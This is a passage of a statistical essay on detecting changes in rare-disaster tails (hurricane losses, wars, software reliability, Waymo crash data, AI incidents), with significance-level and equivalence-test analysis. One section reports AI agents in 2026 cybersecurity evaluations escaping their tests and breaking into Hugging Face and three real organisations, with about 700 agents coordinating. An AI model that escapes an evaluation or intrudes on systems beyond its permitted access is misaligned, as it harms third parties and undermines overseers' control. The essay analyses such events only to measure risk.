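Tropical cyclones remain the most disputed case. Knutson (2019) found detectable changes in storm tracks in some regions, but problems with the data made changes in intensity and frequency harder to establish. The assessment followed the usual practice of preferring a missed change to a false alarm. Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a growing consensus that storms are becoming more intense worldwide. They say Atlantic hurricanes have also become more frequent since 1970, but that researchers disagree on how much of that increase is due to greenhouse gases, cleaner air or natural variability.

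Pielke points to an IPCC projection in which 2°C of warming leaves the worldwide number of category 4 and 5 storms almost unchanged. A change that small would never be detectable in the record. But the projection is a global median and is not specific to the Atlantic, whose storms cause the American losses.

Researchers disagree about past losses as well as future ones. Pielke and others found little trend in American hurricane losses from 1900 to 2005 after adjusting for growth. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Willoughby and others, which found that adjusted losses grew by about 1 per cent a year and tripled between 1900 and 2022. A small difference in the adjustment could explain the disagreement. Underestimating the yearly growth in exposed property by 0.9 percentage points would make the adjusted losses of 1900 look three times too small compared with those of 2022.

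A tripling also looks too large for climate change alone. In the 18-model projection, losses do not double until 2271, and Liu and colleagues attribute only a 15 per cent rise over recent decades to warming. If the tripling is real, natural cycles or something the adjustment missed probably caused much of it. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Pielke co-wrote the studies he defends, and Liu and a co-author work for a firm that invests in insurance risk.

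### What the method needs

These methods shorten the wait because most of the evidence comes from outside the record of past disasters. They require a tested model of how the cause produces the extreme event. STARDEX, a European research project on extremes, makes a similar point: statistics from long records and simulations are not enough without an understanding of how global change leads to local effects.

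Pielke points out that if a loss signal takes centuries to emerge, it will take about as long to learn from losses which projection was right. Researchers therefore have to test the parts of a projection for which data are plentiful. They can compare simulated temperature variability with measurements, and Hawkins and Sutton found that the models overstated it by up to 20 per cent in the northern middle and high latitudes. They can also check whether moisture rises with temperature as physics predicts, and observations outside the tropics largely confirm that it does. Emanuel's storm generator reproduced the observed pattern of hurricanes from 1980 to 2006.

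Passing such tests does not guarantee that the whole chain is right. Emanuel ran the output of four climate models through the same storm generator, and the projections still differed on whether hurricane damage will rise or fall.

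## Whether AI changes too fast for enough events to accumulate

Waiting 40 years to detect a change in hurricane losses is tolerable partly because the warmer climate will still be there by then. But if companies replace their artificial intelligence (AI) systems every few months, enough evidence about one generation of systems may accumulate only after everyone has stopped using it.

### The condition

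A regime is a period in which the process producing the events stays roughly the same. A test can detect that a new regime differs from the old one while it lasts only if:

events needed / events per year < lifetime of the regime in years

The left-hand side is the detection time. If θ doubles at a known date and the new regime lasts one year, a fixed-sample test needs about 33 severe events from that year and 33 from before it. The sequential test needs about 16 on average if both values of θ are known. The table shows how many severe events per year each test needs.

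| Ratio of new θ to old | Test | Regime lasts 3 months | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Fixed sample | 384 | 96 | 19 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | Sequential | 168 | 42 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | Fixed sample | 132 | 33 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | Sequential | 64 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Fixed sample | 52 | 13 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Sequential | 28 | 7 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

These are minimum rates because, with them, the result may arrive only on the regime's last day, too late to affect anything in it. If half of the regime is left for acting on the result, every number in the table doubles.

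A year without severe events also provides little evidence about how often they occur. An absence rules out a rate only if it lasts three times the average wait between events at that rate, so one year rules out only rates above about three events a year.

### Steady drift

AI systems may change a little every week instead of jumping from one regime to the next. Suppose ln θ drifts by g a year, and we estimate θ from the events of the last W years. The estimate uses λW events, where λ is the arrival rate, so the variance of ln θ is about 1/(λW). It is also out of date, because the average event in the window is W/2 years old and ln θ has moved by gW/2 since then. The mean squared error combines the two:

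error² = 1/(λW) + g²W²/4

A longer window makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

W = cube root of 2/(λg²)

With five severe events a year and g = 0.3, which means θ rises by about 35 per cent a year, the best window is about 1.6 years and contains eight events. The typical error in ln θ is then 0.43, and an error about twice that size would put the estimate off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the estimate is 0.5, the true value could be from 0.22 to 1.15, and the chance that an event reaches a thousand times the threshold could be from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2,900.

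| Severe events per year | Best window (g = 0.3) | Events in it | Uncertainty in θ | Uncertainty if θ doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 years | 3 | Factor of 4.2 | Factor of 6.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 years | 8 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 3.0 |
| 50 | 9 months | 38 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.7 |
| 500 | 4 months | 177 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.3 |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the formula uses a normal approximation and three events are too few for it. Halving the error takes four times as many events when θ is constant, but eight times as many per year when θ drifts, because the best window shrinks as events become more frequent.

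Even a slow drift matters if events are rare. If θ for wars drifted by 1 per cent a year, the best window would be about 41 years and contain 12 wars, and the estimate would be uncertain by a factor of two.

Fitting a trend to ln θ instead removes the lag if the drift is steady. But detecting the trend with 80 per cent power takes the cube root of 94/(λg²) years. With five events a year and g = 0.3, that is about 5.9 years, by which time θ would have changed about sixfold.

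### How fast AI is changing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR (2026) found that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months. The time horizon was about one hour for a model released in February 2025 and at least 16 hours for one tested in March 2026.

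Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. The best score has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

Neither measure shows how long a regime lasts for the purpose of estimating harm. A model that can work for twice as long may cause the same kinds of accidents as the last one, or new kinds. If each doubling of the time horizon started a new regime, regimes would last three or four months, and detecting a doubling of θ would take around 100 to 130 severe events a year.

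### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, drawn largely from press reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. That growth implies about 149 incidents for 2023, but the previous edition of the Index had counted 123. Another year of collecting had therefore raised the 2023 count by about a fifth. The count for the latest year in such a database will usually be too low.

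Very few incidents have caused a large loss of life or money. The deadliest well-known entry in the database is the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. That software followed a simple fixed rule, so many people would not call it AI. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in 2012 because of faulty trading software, which also followed fixed rules. In 2021 the property company Zillow wrote off about $300 million after it used its pricing model to buy houses and overpaid for them.

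If a severe event is one that kills at least ten people or costs at least 100 million dollars, these examples include four in about 15 years, counting the two crashes separately. That is roughly 0.3 a year, about the same rate as wars above Clauset's threshold. The list is surely incomplete, and the count depends on what qualifies as AI and as an accident. Including military targeting software, where the users intend the deaths, would change the tail entirely. But even at three times 0.3 a year, collecting 33 severe events would take more than 35 years.

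The rate will probably rise as more people use AI. If it doubled every year from 0.3 a year, it would reach 33 a year in about seven years. The statistical test would then have enough data because so many harmful events had occurred.

### How growth in reporting imitates a change in the tail

Recorded incidents could be growing because of more harm, more use or more reporting. As with lists of wars, a change in reporting alone can shift the estimate of θ. Suppose the true θ stays at 0.5 and the database catches every event above ten times the threshold, but only 20 per cent of smaller events in the first year and 57 per cent in the second. The total count then rises by 56 per cent, as it did between 2023 and 2024, and the estimate of θ rises from 0.30 to 0.41.

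That is a 35 per cent rise in one year, the same as the drift in the earlier example, although only the reporting has changed.

### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the first in April. Neither company reported any deaths in its disclosure.

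Estimating the tail would first require deciding how many events these were. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one event or 700, and Anthropic's breaches as one or three. The 700 agents exchanged messages and worked on the same target, so their actions were far from independent, and counting them separately would add very little information about θ.

The timing also resembles the rise in near-miss reports after an accident. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face announced the July attack, and at least some of the breaches were months old. Other companies may have had similar incidents that nobody has looked for yet.

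The incidents also changed the conditions that had produced them. OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its controls, and Anthropic temporarily halted external cybersecurity evaluations. A later count of intrusions would therefore come from a different regime, in which companies isolate their agents more carefully and look harder for escapes. Severe events often prompt such changes, which leaves researchers with only one or two events from each regime.

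### What testing can establish beforehand

Engineers faced this problem with computers that control aircraft, which were often required to have a failure probability of about one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated that one computer would have to run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to produce a single failure at that rate. Ten thousand computers running together would take 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

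AI services can accumulate hours of use much faster. A million conversations running around the clock would add up to 10 billion hours in about 14 months. But the developer would probably have replaced the model by then, and the testing would have been done on users. A million copies of the same model share the same faults, so a rare situation that makes one copy fail may make all of them fail.

Tests can sometimes run faster than real use. Butler and Finelli show that a system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could pass the same test in 1.3 years instead of a million years. They add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. This is a serious obstacle to speeding up tests of AI agents, whose work can take hours and is hard to check.

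Software developers also fix the faults they find, which changes the system under test. Reliability growth models use data from the whole series of versions by fitting a trend to the failure rate as developers remove bugs. In one experiment, removing bugs brought a program's failure probability down from 98 per cent per input to 0.08 per cent by the sixth measurement. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 bugs. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing, and the equivalent figures for the other five programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

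Their main calculation assumes a constant probability of failure per input. They note that even more testing would be needed if that probability varied over time.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a Bayesian argument. If we start with no preference for any failure rate over another, and a system then runs for a time t without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time s without failing is t/(t + s). For an AI model that has been in use for two months without a catastrophe, this formula gives an even chance of another two months without one, and only a 1 in 7 chance of another year.

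Few people would accept odds that bad for most AI models in use today. Those who reject them are drawing on other knowledge, such as what the model can do and who has access to it. That may be reasonable, but it means their confidence comes almost entirely from the prior rather than from the two quiet months.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". Rob Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that where they can, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible, since software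 with a modest reliability target is much easier to test than an aircraft's flight controls.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of whether these limits hold in practice, because they drive many miles and could crash on any of them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive to demonstrate its safety. Their benchmarks were the American rates for human drivers of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

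| What the fleet has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20 per cent lower (80 per cent power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

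The 275 million miles come from the rule about absences, because human drivers would cause three deaths over that distance on average. The 11 billion miles would contain about 99 deaths even at the lower rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance and about 500 years to cover the second. The human benchmark also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not prove safety before release, and recommended regulations designed to change with the technology.

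Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is more than every figure in the last two columns of the table and less than every figure in the first. The total was a little over 220 million miles at the end of March, so Waymo now covers about 50 million miles a quarter, roughly nine times the pace of the imaginary fleet.

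The next table compares Waymo's crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. The crash counts are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
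| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

With only three serious crashes, the 95 per cent interval for the last reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. The reduction is still clear, and because it is so large, detecting it took far less driving than detecting a 20 per cent improvement would have.

Waymo's crashes were also less severe on average. About 1 in 60 of its injury crashes involved a serious injury or death, compared with 1 in 18 for human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about ten serious crashes, and the chance of three or fewer would be under 1 per cent. But Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes as serious, and records the severity as unknown when it can't obtain a report in time. If a few of those unknown crashes were serious, the difference could disappear.

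Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a significant result. If its true death rate is 80 per cent below the national rate, an exact test would need about 580 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At its present pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

Waymo treats years of changing software as one regime by combining the miles from all versions, and says that splitting them would reduce statistical power. An older count on its website has 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Subtracting this from the current total leaves about 46 in the next 200 million miles, so the rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles. The G statistic for this change is 9.9, above the cut-off of 3.84. The human benchmark only fell from 1.65 to 1.61, so easier streets don't explain the drop, though a change in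 how Waymo counts crashes might.

If the fall is real, the pooled reduction of 82 per cent understates how well the recent cars perform, because the reduction over the later miles was about 86 per cent. Pooling did little harm here because the software was improving. If a new version were worse, the decline would be hard to see in pooled data until that version had driven a large share of the total miles.

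Waymo assessed its own cars, but the crash data come from reports it must file with federal regulators. Other researchers can download the data, and peer-reviewed papers describe the method. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

The bigger limitation for a study of tails is that these are all ordinary crashes. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new kind of risk for driverless cars, and an attack or software fault could affect the whole fleet at once. Data on a million separate crashes would be almost no help in estimating the chance of such a fleet-wide event.

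### If institutions set the pace

Short regimes may be less of a problem if harm from AI depends more on hospitals, banks, power companies and regulators than on the model, because these organisations change slowly. If θ drifts by only 3 per cent a year as a result, then with five events a year the best window grows from 1.6 to 7.6 years, and the uncertainty falls from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 1.5.

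Anthropic's breaches give this some support. They involved three models, and the company traced the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. The same human mistake produced the same kind of harm across versions, so it is reasonable to count the breaches together.

The reply assumes that institutions would have contained a more capable model in the same way. That is doubtful for break-ins, because a model has to be capable enough to find the gap that someone has left. The reply also assumes that institutions change slowly, but they can change within weeks of an accident, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Even if the drift is slow, the calculation requires five severe events a year. At the present rate of about 0.3 a year, the best window would be almost 20 years, with about six events, and the estimate would be uncertain by a factor of 2.7.

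### Modelling severity as a function of capability

A researcher could assume that ln θ changes by a fixed amount each time the time horizon doubles, instead of treating every model as a new regime. Events from all the models would then help estimate that amount, and the estimate would give a forecast for the next model.

Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and ln θ falls by 0.1 per doublling, which makes the tail heavier. Over three years, the horizon would double nine times, and detecting the relationship between the horizon and θ with 80 per cent power would take about 116 severe events, or 39 a year. Detecting a plain trend over time would take exactly as many, because the number of doublings is proportional to the time elapsed.

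The data couldn't show whether AI capability was responsible for a change in harm, because the number of users, the amount of reporting and the skill of criminals have all grown over the same years. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare the harm from models of very different capability in use in the same month. That comparison is also difficult, because people tend to give the strongest models the most dangerous work.

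The method also needs a measure that keeps up with new models. METR says its tests include relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do, and it considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it may measure models some time after their release and may skip some entirely. The missing values would therefore fall among the newest and strongest models, where the forecast matters most.

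Reliability growth models can also require extending a trend far beyond the data. The fitted line for the program with six measurements looked good, with a correlation of −0.91, but Butler and Finelli had to extend it over 11 powers of ten to reach the aircraft standard. Extending a trend from today's AI incidents to a catastrophe that kills millions would mean trusting it similarly far beyond the data.

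### Pooling small events

The last option is to count many more small events. A one-year regime requires 33 events a year, 110 times the rate of 0.3. At θ = 0.5, reaching that rate would mean lowering the threshold by a factor of 110², or about 12,000, from $100 million to about $8,000.

At a threshold of 8,000 dollars, most of the events would probably be ordinary frauds in which someone used AI to write a message or copy a voice. We might learn a lot from them about how often criminals use AI, but they have little to do with how an agent breaks into a company or how a fault spreads through a power grid. The calculation assumes that one power law with the same θ covers all of these, but wars stop following their power law not far below Clauset's threshold.

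Driverless cars come closest to meeting the assumption, since minor and serious crashes often have the same causes and regulators require reports of both. Companies could create similar conditions for AI agents by recording every attempt to leave a test environment, including failed ones, under rules that don't change with the news. Such an automatic log could collect hundreds of events in a month from a single model. The link between these events and large disasters would still be an assumption, as it is in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues.

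## What to report and decide when the test is too weak

At about 0.3 severe events a year, a test for a change in the tail of AI accidents would almost certainly produce no significant result, whether or not the tail had changed. Most tests on the sizes of wars also produce none. The usual summary, "no significant change", is easy to misread as "no change", and Lakens (2017) writes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often make this mistake themselves.

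Hjort splits the war record into 37 wars before a proposed date of change and 14 after it. If θ rose by a factor of 1.5 at that date, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect the rise only 25 per cent of the time. A non-significant result would appear in 75 of every 100 records where θ changed and in 95 of every 100 where it didn't. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should therefore lower the chance of a change from 50 to 44 per cent. The same result is stronger evidence against a doubling of θ, for which the chance would fall from 50 to 30 per cent.

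### What to publish instead

If the estimate of θ is 0.53 in both groups, the estimated ratio is exactly 1, which looks as much like no change in the tail as any result could.

The researcher should first give the minimum detectable change. With 37 and 14 wars, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of 0.314, and 80 per cent power requires a true difference of 2.80 standard errors, or 0.88. The test would therefore reliably detect only a rise in θ by a factor of at least 2.4 or a fall to at most 0.42 times its old value. A rise by a factor of 2.4 would make wars as deadly as the Second World War about 330 times rarer, and a fall to 0.42 times the old value would make them 11 times as frequent.

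The next step is a 95 per cent interval for the ratio. On the log scale, it extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.615, on either side of the estimate, which is zero here. Converting back gives a range from 0.54 to 1.85.

The last step is to translate the ratio of tail indices into the frequency of the largest wars, because few readers have an intuition for such ratios. The table does this for wars as deadly as the Second World War, with the arrival rate λ held fixed at 51 wars in 181 years.

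| Ratio | θ after the date | Chance that a war above the threshold is as deadly as the Second World War | Average wait for such a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.29 | 1 in 9 | 33 years |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 in 61 | 217 years |
| 1.85 | 0.98 | 1 in 2,000 | 7,200 years |

So a record with "no significant change" is compatible with such wars having become anywhere from 6.6 times as frequent to 33 times rarer. These figures treat the earlier θ as exactly 0.53, but 37 wars are too few to estimate it that precisely. If the earlier θ instead takes the value that best fits the data at each end of the interval, the range runs from 9 times as frequent to 17 times rarer, which is hardly more informative. Clauset argues that the record limits how large any change since 1945 could have been, and an interval like this one puts a number on that limit.

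The interval can include changes larger than the minimum detectable change, though people sometimes treat the minimum detectable change as that limit. Suppose the estimated ratio had been 1.8. With 37 and 14 wars this is not significant, and the minimum detectable ratio is still 2.4, but the interval now runs from 0.97 to 3.3, so a ratio of 3 remains possible. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) gives a similar example with a sample average of 2 and a standard error just above 1. The result is not significant, and 4 lies inside the 95 per cent interval even though the test had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a true average of 4. The minimum detectable change for wars depends only on how many there are, so a researcher can publish it before looking at their sizes, whereas the interval also depends on the sizes.

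### Power computed from the result

When a test finds no significant effect, journal editors and reviewers sometimes ask for its "observed power". To calculate it, the researcher assumes that the true effect equals the estimated one and works out how often the test would detect it. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended some form of power calculation after the experiment.

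In the example with a ratio of 1, the estimated effect is zero, so the observed power is the chance of announcing a change when there is none, which is 5 per cent whether there are 51 wars or 51,000. Hoenig and Heisey show that for a given test and significance level, observed power depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information once the p-value is known. In an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, observed power is about 50 per cent when the p-value is 0.05, 25 per cent when it is 0.2 and 10 per cent when it is 0.5.

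Observed power can also mislead. Of two non-significant results, the one closer to significance has the higher observed power. Someone who takes high observed power and a non-significant result as evidence of no change will therefore be more confident that nothing changed in the record with stronger evidence of a change.

The objection is to calculating power from the observed effect, not to calculating it after the study. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues against treating power analysis as always good before a study and always suspect after it. Spagat and colleagues calculated the power of their test on Project Mars for a range of possible slowdowns, which is legitimate because they didn't take those slowdowns from their result. Hoenig and Heisey are stricter and think power calculations add nothing to what the data show once a researcher has a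 confidence interval. They still recommend power calculations for planning. For wars, planning includes working out how long to wait for enough data.

### Showing that a change was small

A researcher who wants to claim continuity has to show that any change was smaller than a stated margin. In equivalence testing, the researcher does this by rejecting the hypothesis that θ changed by at least the margin, rather than the usual hypothesis of no change.

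The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against a fall as large. Donald Schuirmann showed in 1987 that a researcher can do both at once by checking whether a confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. A test at the 5 per cent level uses the 90 per cent interval, not the 95, because each one-sided test puts its 5 per cent on one side.

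With 37 and 14 wars and an estimated ratio of 1, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.60 to 1.68. If the margin for a negligible change is a factor of 1.5 in either direction, this record fails, as would any other record with the same numbers of wars, because the interval is wider than the margin. The record passes if the margin is a factor of 2, but a change that made another Second World War 61 times less likely would then count as negligible.

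The margin for calling a change negligible should depend on the consequences of that change. Dixon and Pechmann (2005), in *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, propose treating a trend in an animal population as negligible if the population would take at least 20 years to double or halve, or at least 10 years under a looser standard. Of the four amphibian populations they tested, only one gave significant evidence of a negligible trend.

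The test needs about 17.1 / (ln R)² wars on each side to give an 80 per cent chance of passing when θ is constant, where R is the margin.

| Margin R | Wars needed on each side | Years on each side | Largest changes that would count as negligible, for wars of Second World War size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 344 | 1,220 | 2.8 times rarer, or 2.3 times as frequent |
| 1.5 | 104 | 370 | 7.8 times rarer, or 3.9 times as frequent |
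| 2 | 36 | 127 | 61 times rarer, or 7.8 times as frequent |
| 3 | 14 | 50 | 3,750 times rarer, or 16 times as frequent |

Having only 51 earlier wars again limits the test. However many later wars there are, a test with a margin tighter than 1.5 would have less than an 80 per cent chance of passing, and one with a margin tighter than about 1.26 could never pass. Showing that large wars are as dangerous as they were in the 19th century is about as hard as showing that they aren't.

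### Choosing the significance level from the costs

Someone deciding whether to build a flood wall has to choose even when there isn't enough data, because not building is also a decision. In *Likelihood of societal preparedness for global change*, Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen (2013) explain that a false alarm leaves a town over-prepared, with money wasted on a wall it didn't need, while a missed trend leaves it under-prepared, with flood damage it could have avoided. They found that studies of trends in natural hazards nearly always fix the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent and don't report the risk of missing a trend.

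Their formula for the second error needs only the length of the record and the correlation between the size of the yearly flood and the year. With 50 years of data and a true correlation of 0.3, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level misses the trend 29 per cent of the time. At a 27 per cent level, it misses the trend only 6 per cent of the time. To reduce both errors at once, the town needs a better model of the trend or a longer record.

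*A risk-based approach to flood management decisions in a nonstationary world* (Rosner, Vogel and Kirshen, 2014) judges decisions by expected regret, which combines these probabilities with monetary losses. Regret is the extra loss from a decision compared with the best decision in hindsight, and expected regret weights each possible regret by its probability.

Suppose a levee costs $20 million and would prevent $80 million of damage if floods are growing, but nothing if they aren't. The regret is $20 million if the town builds it needlessly and 80 − 20 = $60 million if the town fails to build it when floods are growing. If the town thinks a trend is as likely as not, the expected regret of a test is half of (20 × the false-alarm rate + 60 × the chance of a miss). A test at the conventional 5 per cent level has an expected regret of $9.3 million. Building the levee without looking at any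 data has an expected regret of $10 million, so the conventional test is hardly worth doing. The best level here is 27 per cent, which lowers the expected regret to $4.4 million.

| Cost of a missed trend, compared with a false alarm | Best significance level | Chance of missing the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 times | 5% | 29% |
| Equal | 14% | 14% |
| 3 times | 27% | 6% |
| 10 times | 48% | 2% |

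The usual 5 per cent significance level makes sense for this record if a false alarm costs about three and a half times as much as a missed trend (first row). But Schultz (2014), in a summary for the American Geophysical Union, writes that flood damage from under-preparing often far exceeds the cost of over-investing.

The prior matters as much as the costs. *Error Costs When Testing at Multiple Alpha Levels* (2024) distinguishes minimising the summed costs of errors from minimising their expected total, which depends on the prior. If the town put the chance of a trend at 10 per cent instead of 50, the best significance level for the same levee would drop from 27 to 6 per cent.

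Hecht, Vogel and colleagues, in *Decision trees for incorporating the likelihood of excessive hydrologic alteration*, apply expected regret to a simulated hydroelectric dam. They also use Bayes' theorem to turn error rates into the chance that the conclusion is wrong. For the levee, if a test at the 5 per cent level finds no change, there is still a 24 per cent chance that floods are growing. The expected regret is then about $14 million for not building and $15 million for building, so even a negative result only slightly favours not building.

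The dam they studied cut the river's high flows by 37 per cent and raised its low flows by 66 per cent, exceeding the assumed ecosystem limits of 30 and 50 per cent. The p-values were 0.09 and 0.10, so an operator who followed the 5 per cent rule would have changed nothing. Weighing the risk of a false alarm against the risk of a missed change favoured protecting the river, which would have reduced electricity generation by 13 per cent. But when they valued hydropower nearly eight times as highly as the river, the best choice under some limits accepted more risk to the river than to the electricity supply. They also calculated statistical power from the observed change, a practice Hoenig and Heisey criticise.

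Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, avoid that by deciding in advance what size of effect would matter. Applied to the 37 and 14 wars, with a change by a factor of 1.5 and the two kinds of error treated as equally bad, their method gives a significance level of 25 per cent and a 43 per cent chance of missing the change. If a change is as likely as not, the test would be wrong 34 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent at the usual level. Choosing the level this way helps a little, but there are still too few wars for a reliable test.

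### The case against acting on weak signals

An agency that used the 27 per cent level on 20 rivers where nothing had changed would build about five useless levees. The number could be higher, because the false-alarm rate in the calculation may be too low. Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that natural persistence, in which wet years follow wet years, can look like a trend if the researcher uses an unsuitable test.

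A lenient significance level also makes it easier to get the result one wants. If nothing has changed, someone who can choose among five independent data sets will find at least one significant result 23 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, and 79 per cent of the time at the 27 per cent level. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, suggests that the long peace may be an example of the Texan sharpshooter fallacy, in which someone fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. It argues that wars are so far apart that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

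An analyst can choose the assumed harm of each kind of error to favour a conclusion as easily as they can choose data. If someone claims that missing a change would be a thousand times worse than a false alarm, the best significance level for the flood test rises above 95 per cent, and the town builds almost regardless of the data. Such claims are easy to make about catastrophes because, at θ = 0.53, the mean size of a war is infinite unless a maximum is assumed.

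These are good reasons to fix the date, the threshold, the margin and the costs before looking at the data. They are weaker reasons to go back to 5 per cent, because that level also implies a relative weight for false alarms and missed changes, which nobody chose. Mudge and colleagues think researchers should treat the two errors as equally serious unless they can justify another weighting. Where no single effect size is clearly right, they suggest giving results for a small, a medium and a large one. A planner can likewise give results for several cost ratios and show the ratio at which the decision changes.

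A false claim that large wars have become less deadly may lead governments to neglect the alliances and treaties that prevent them, while a false claim that they have become deadlier would mostly lead to unneeded precautions. This is a reason to require stronger evidence for a claimed decline in deadliness than for a claimed increase. The sharpshooter objection is aimed mainly at claims of decline.

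People can act on a weak signal without overstating it. A hydrologist can report that the record does not establish a trend, and the town can still build a levee because it considers a one-in-four chance of growing floods too high. How strong the signal should be also depends on whether the action can be reversed. Other things equal, a dam operator can act on a weaker signal than a town considering a levee, because the operator can restore the old release rules the following year, while the town can't get its money back.
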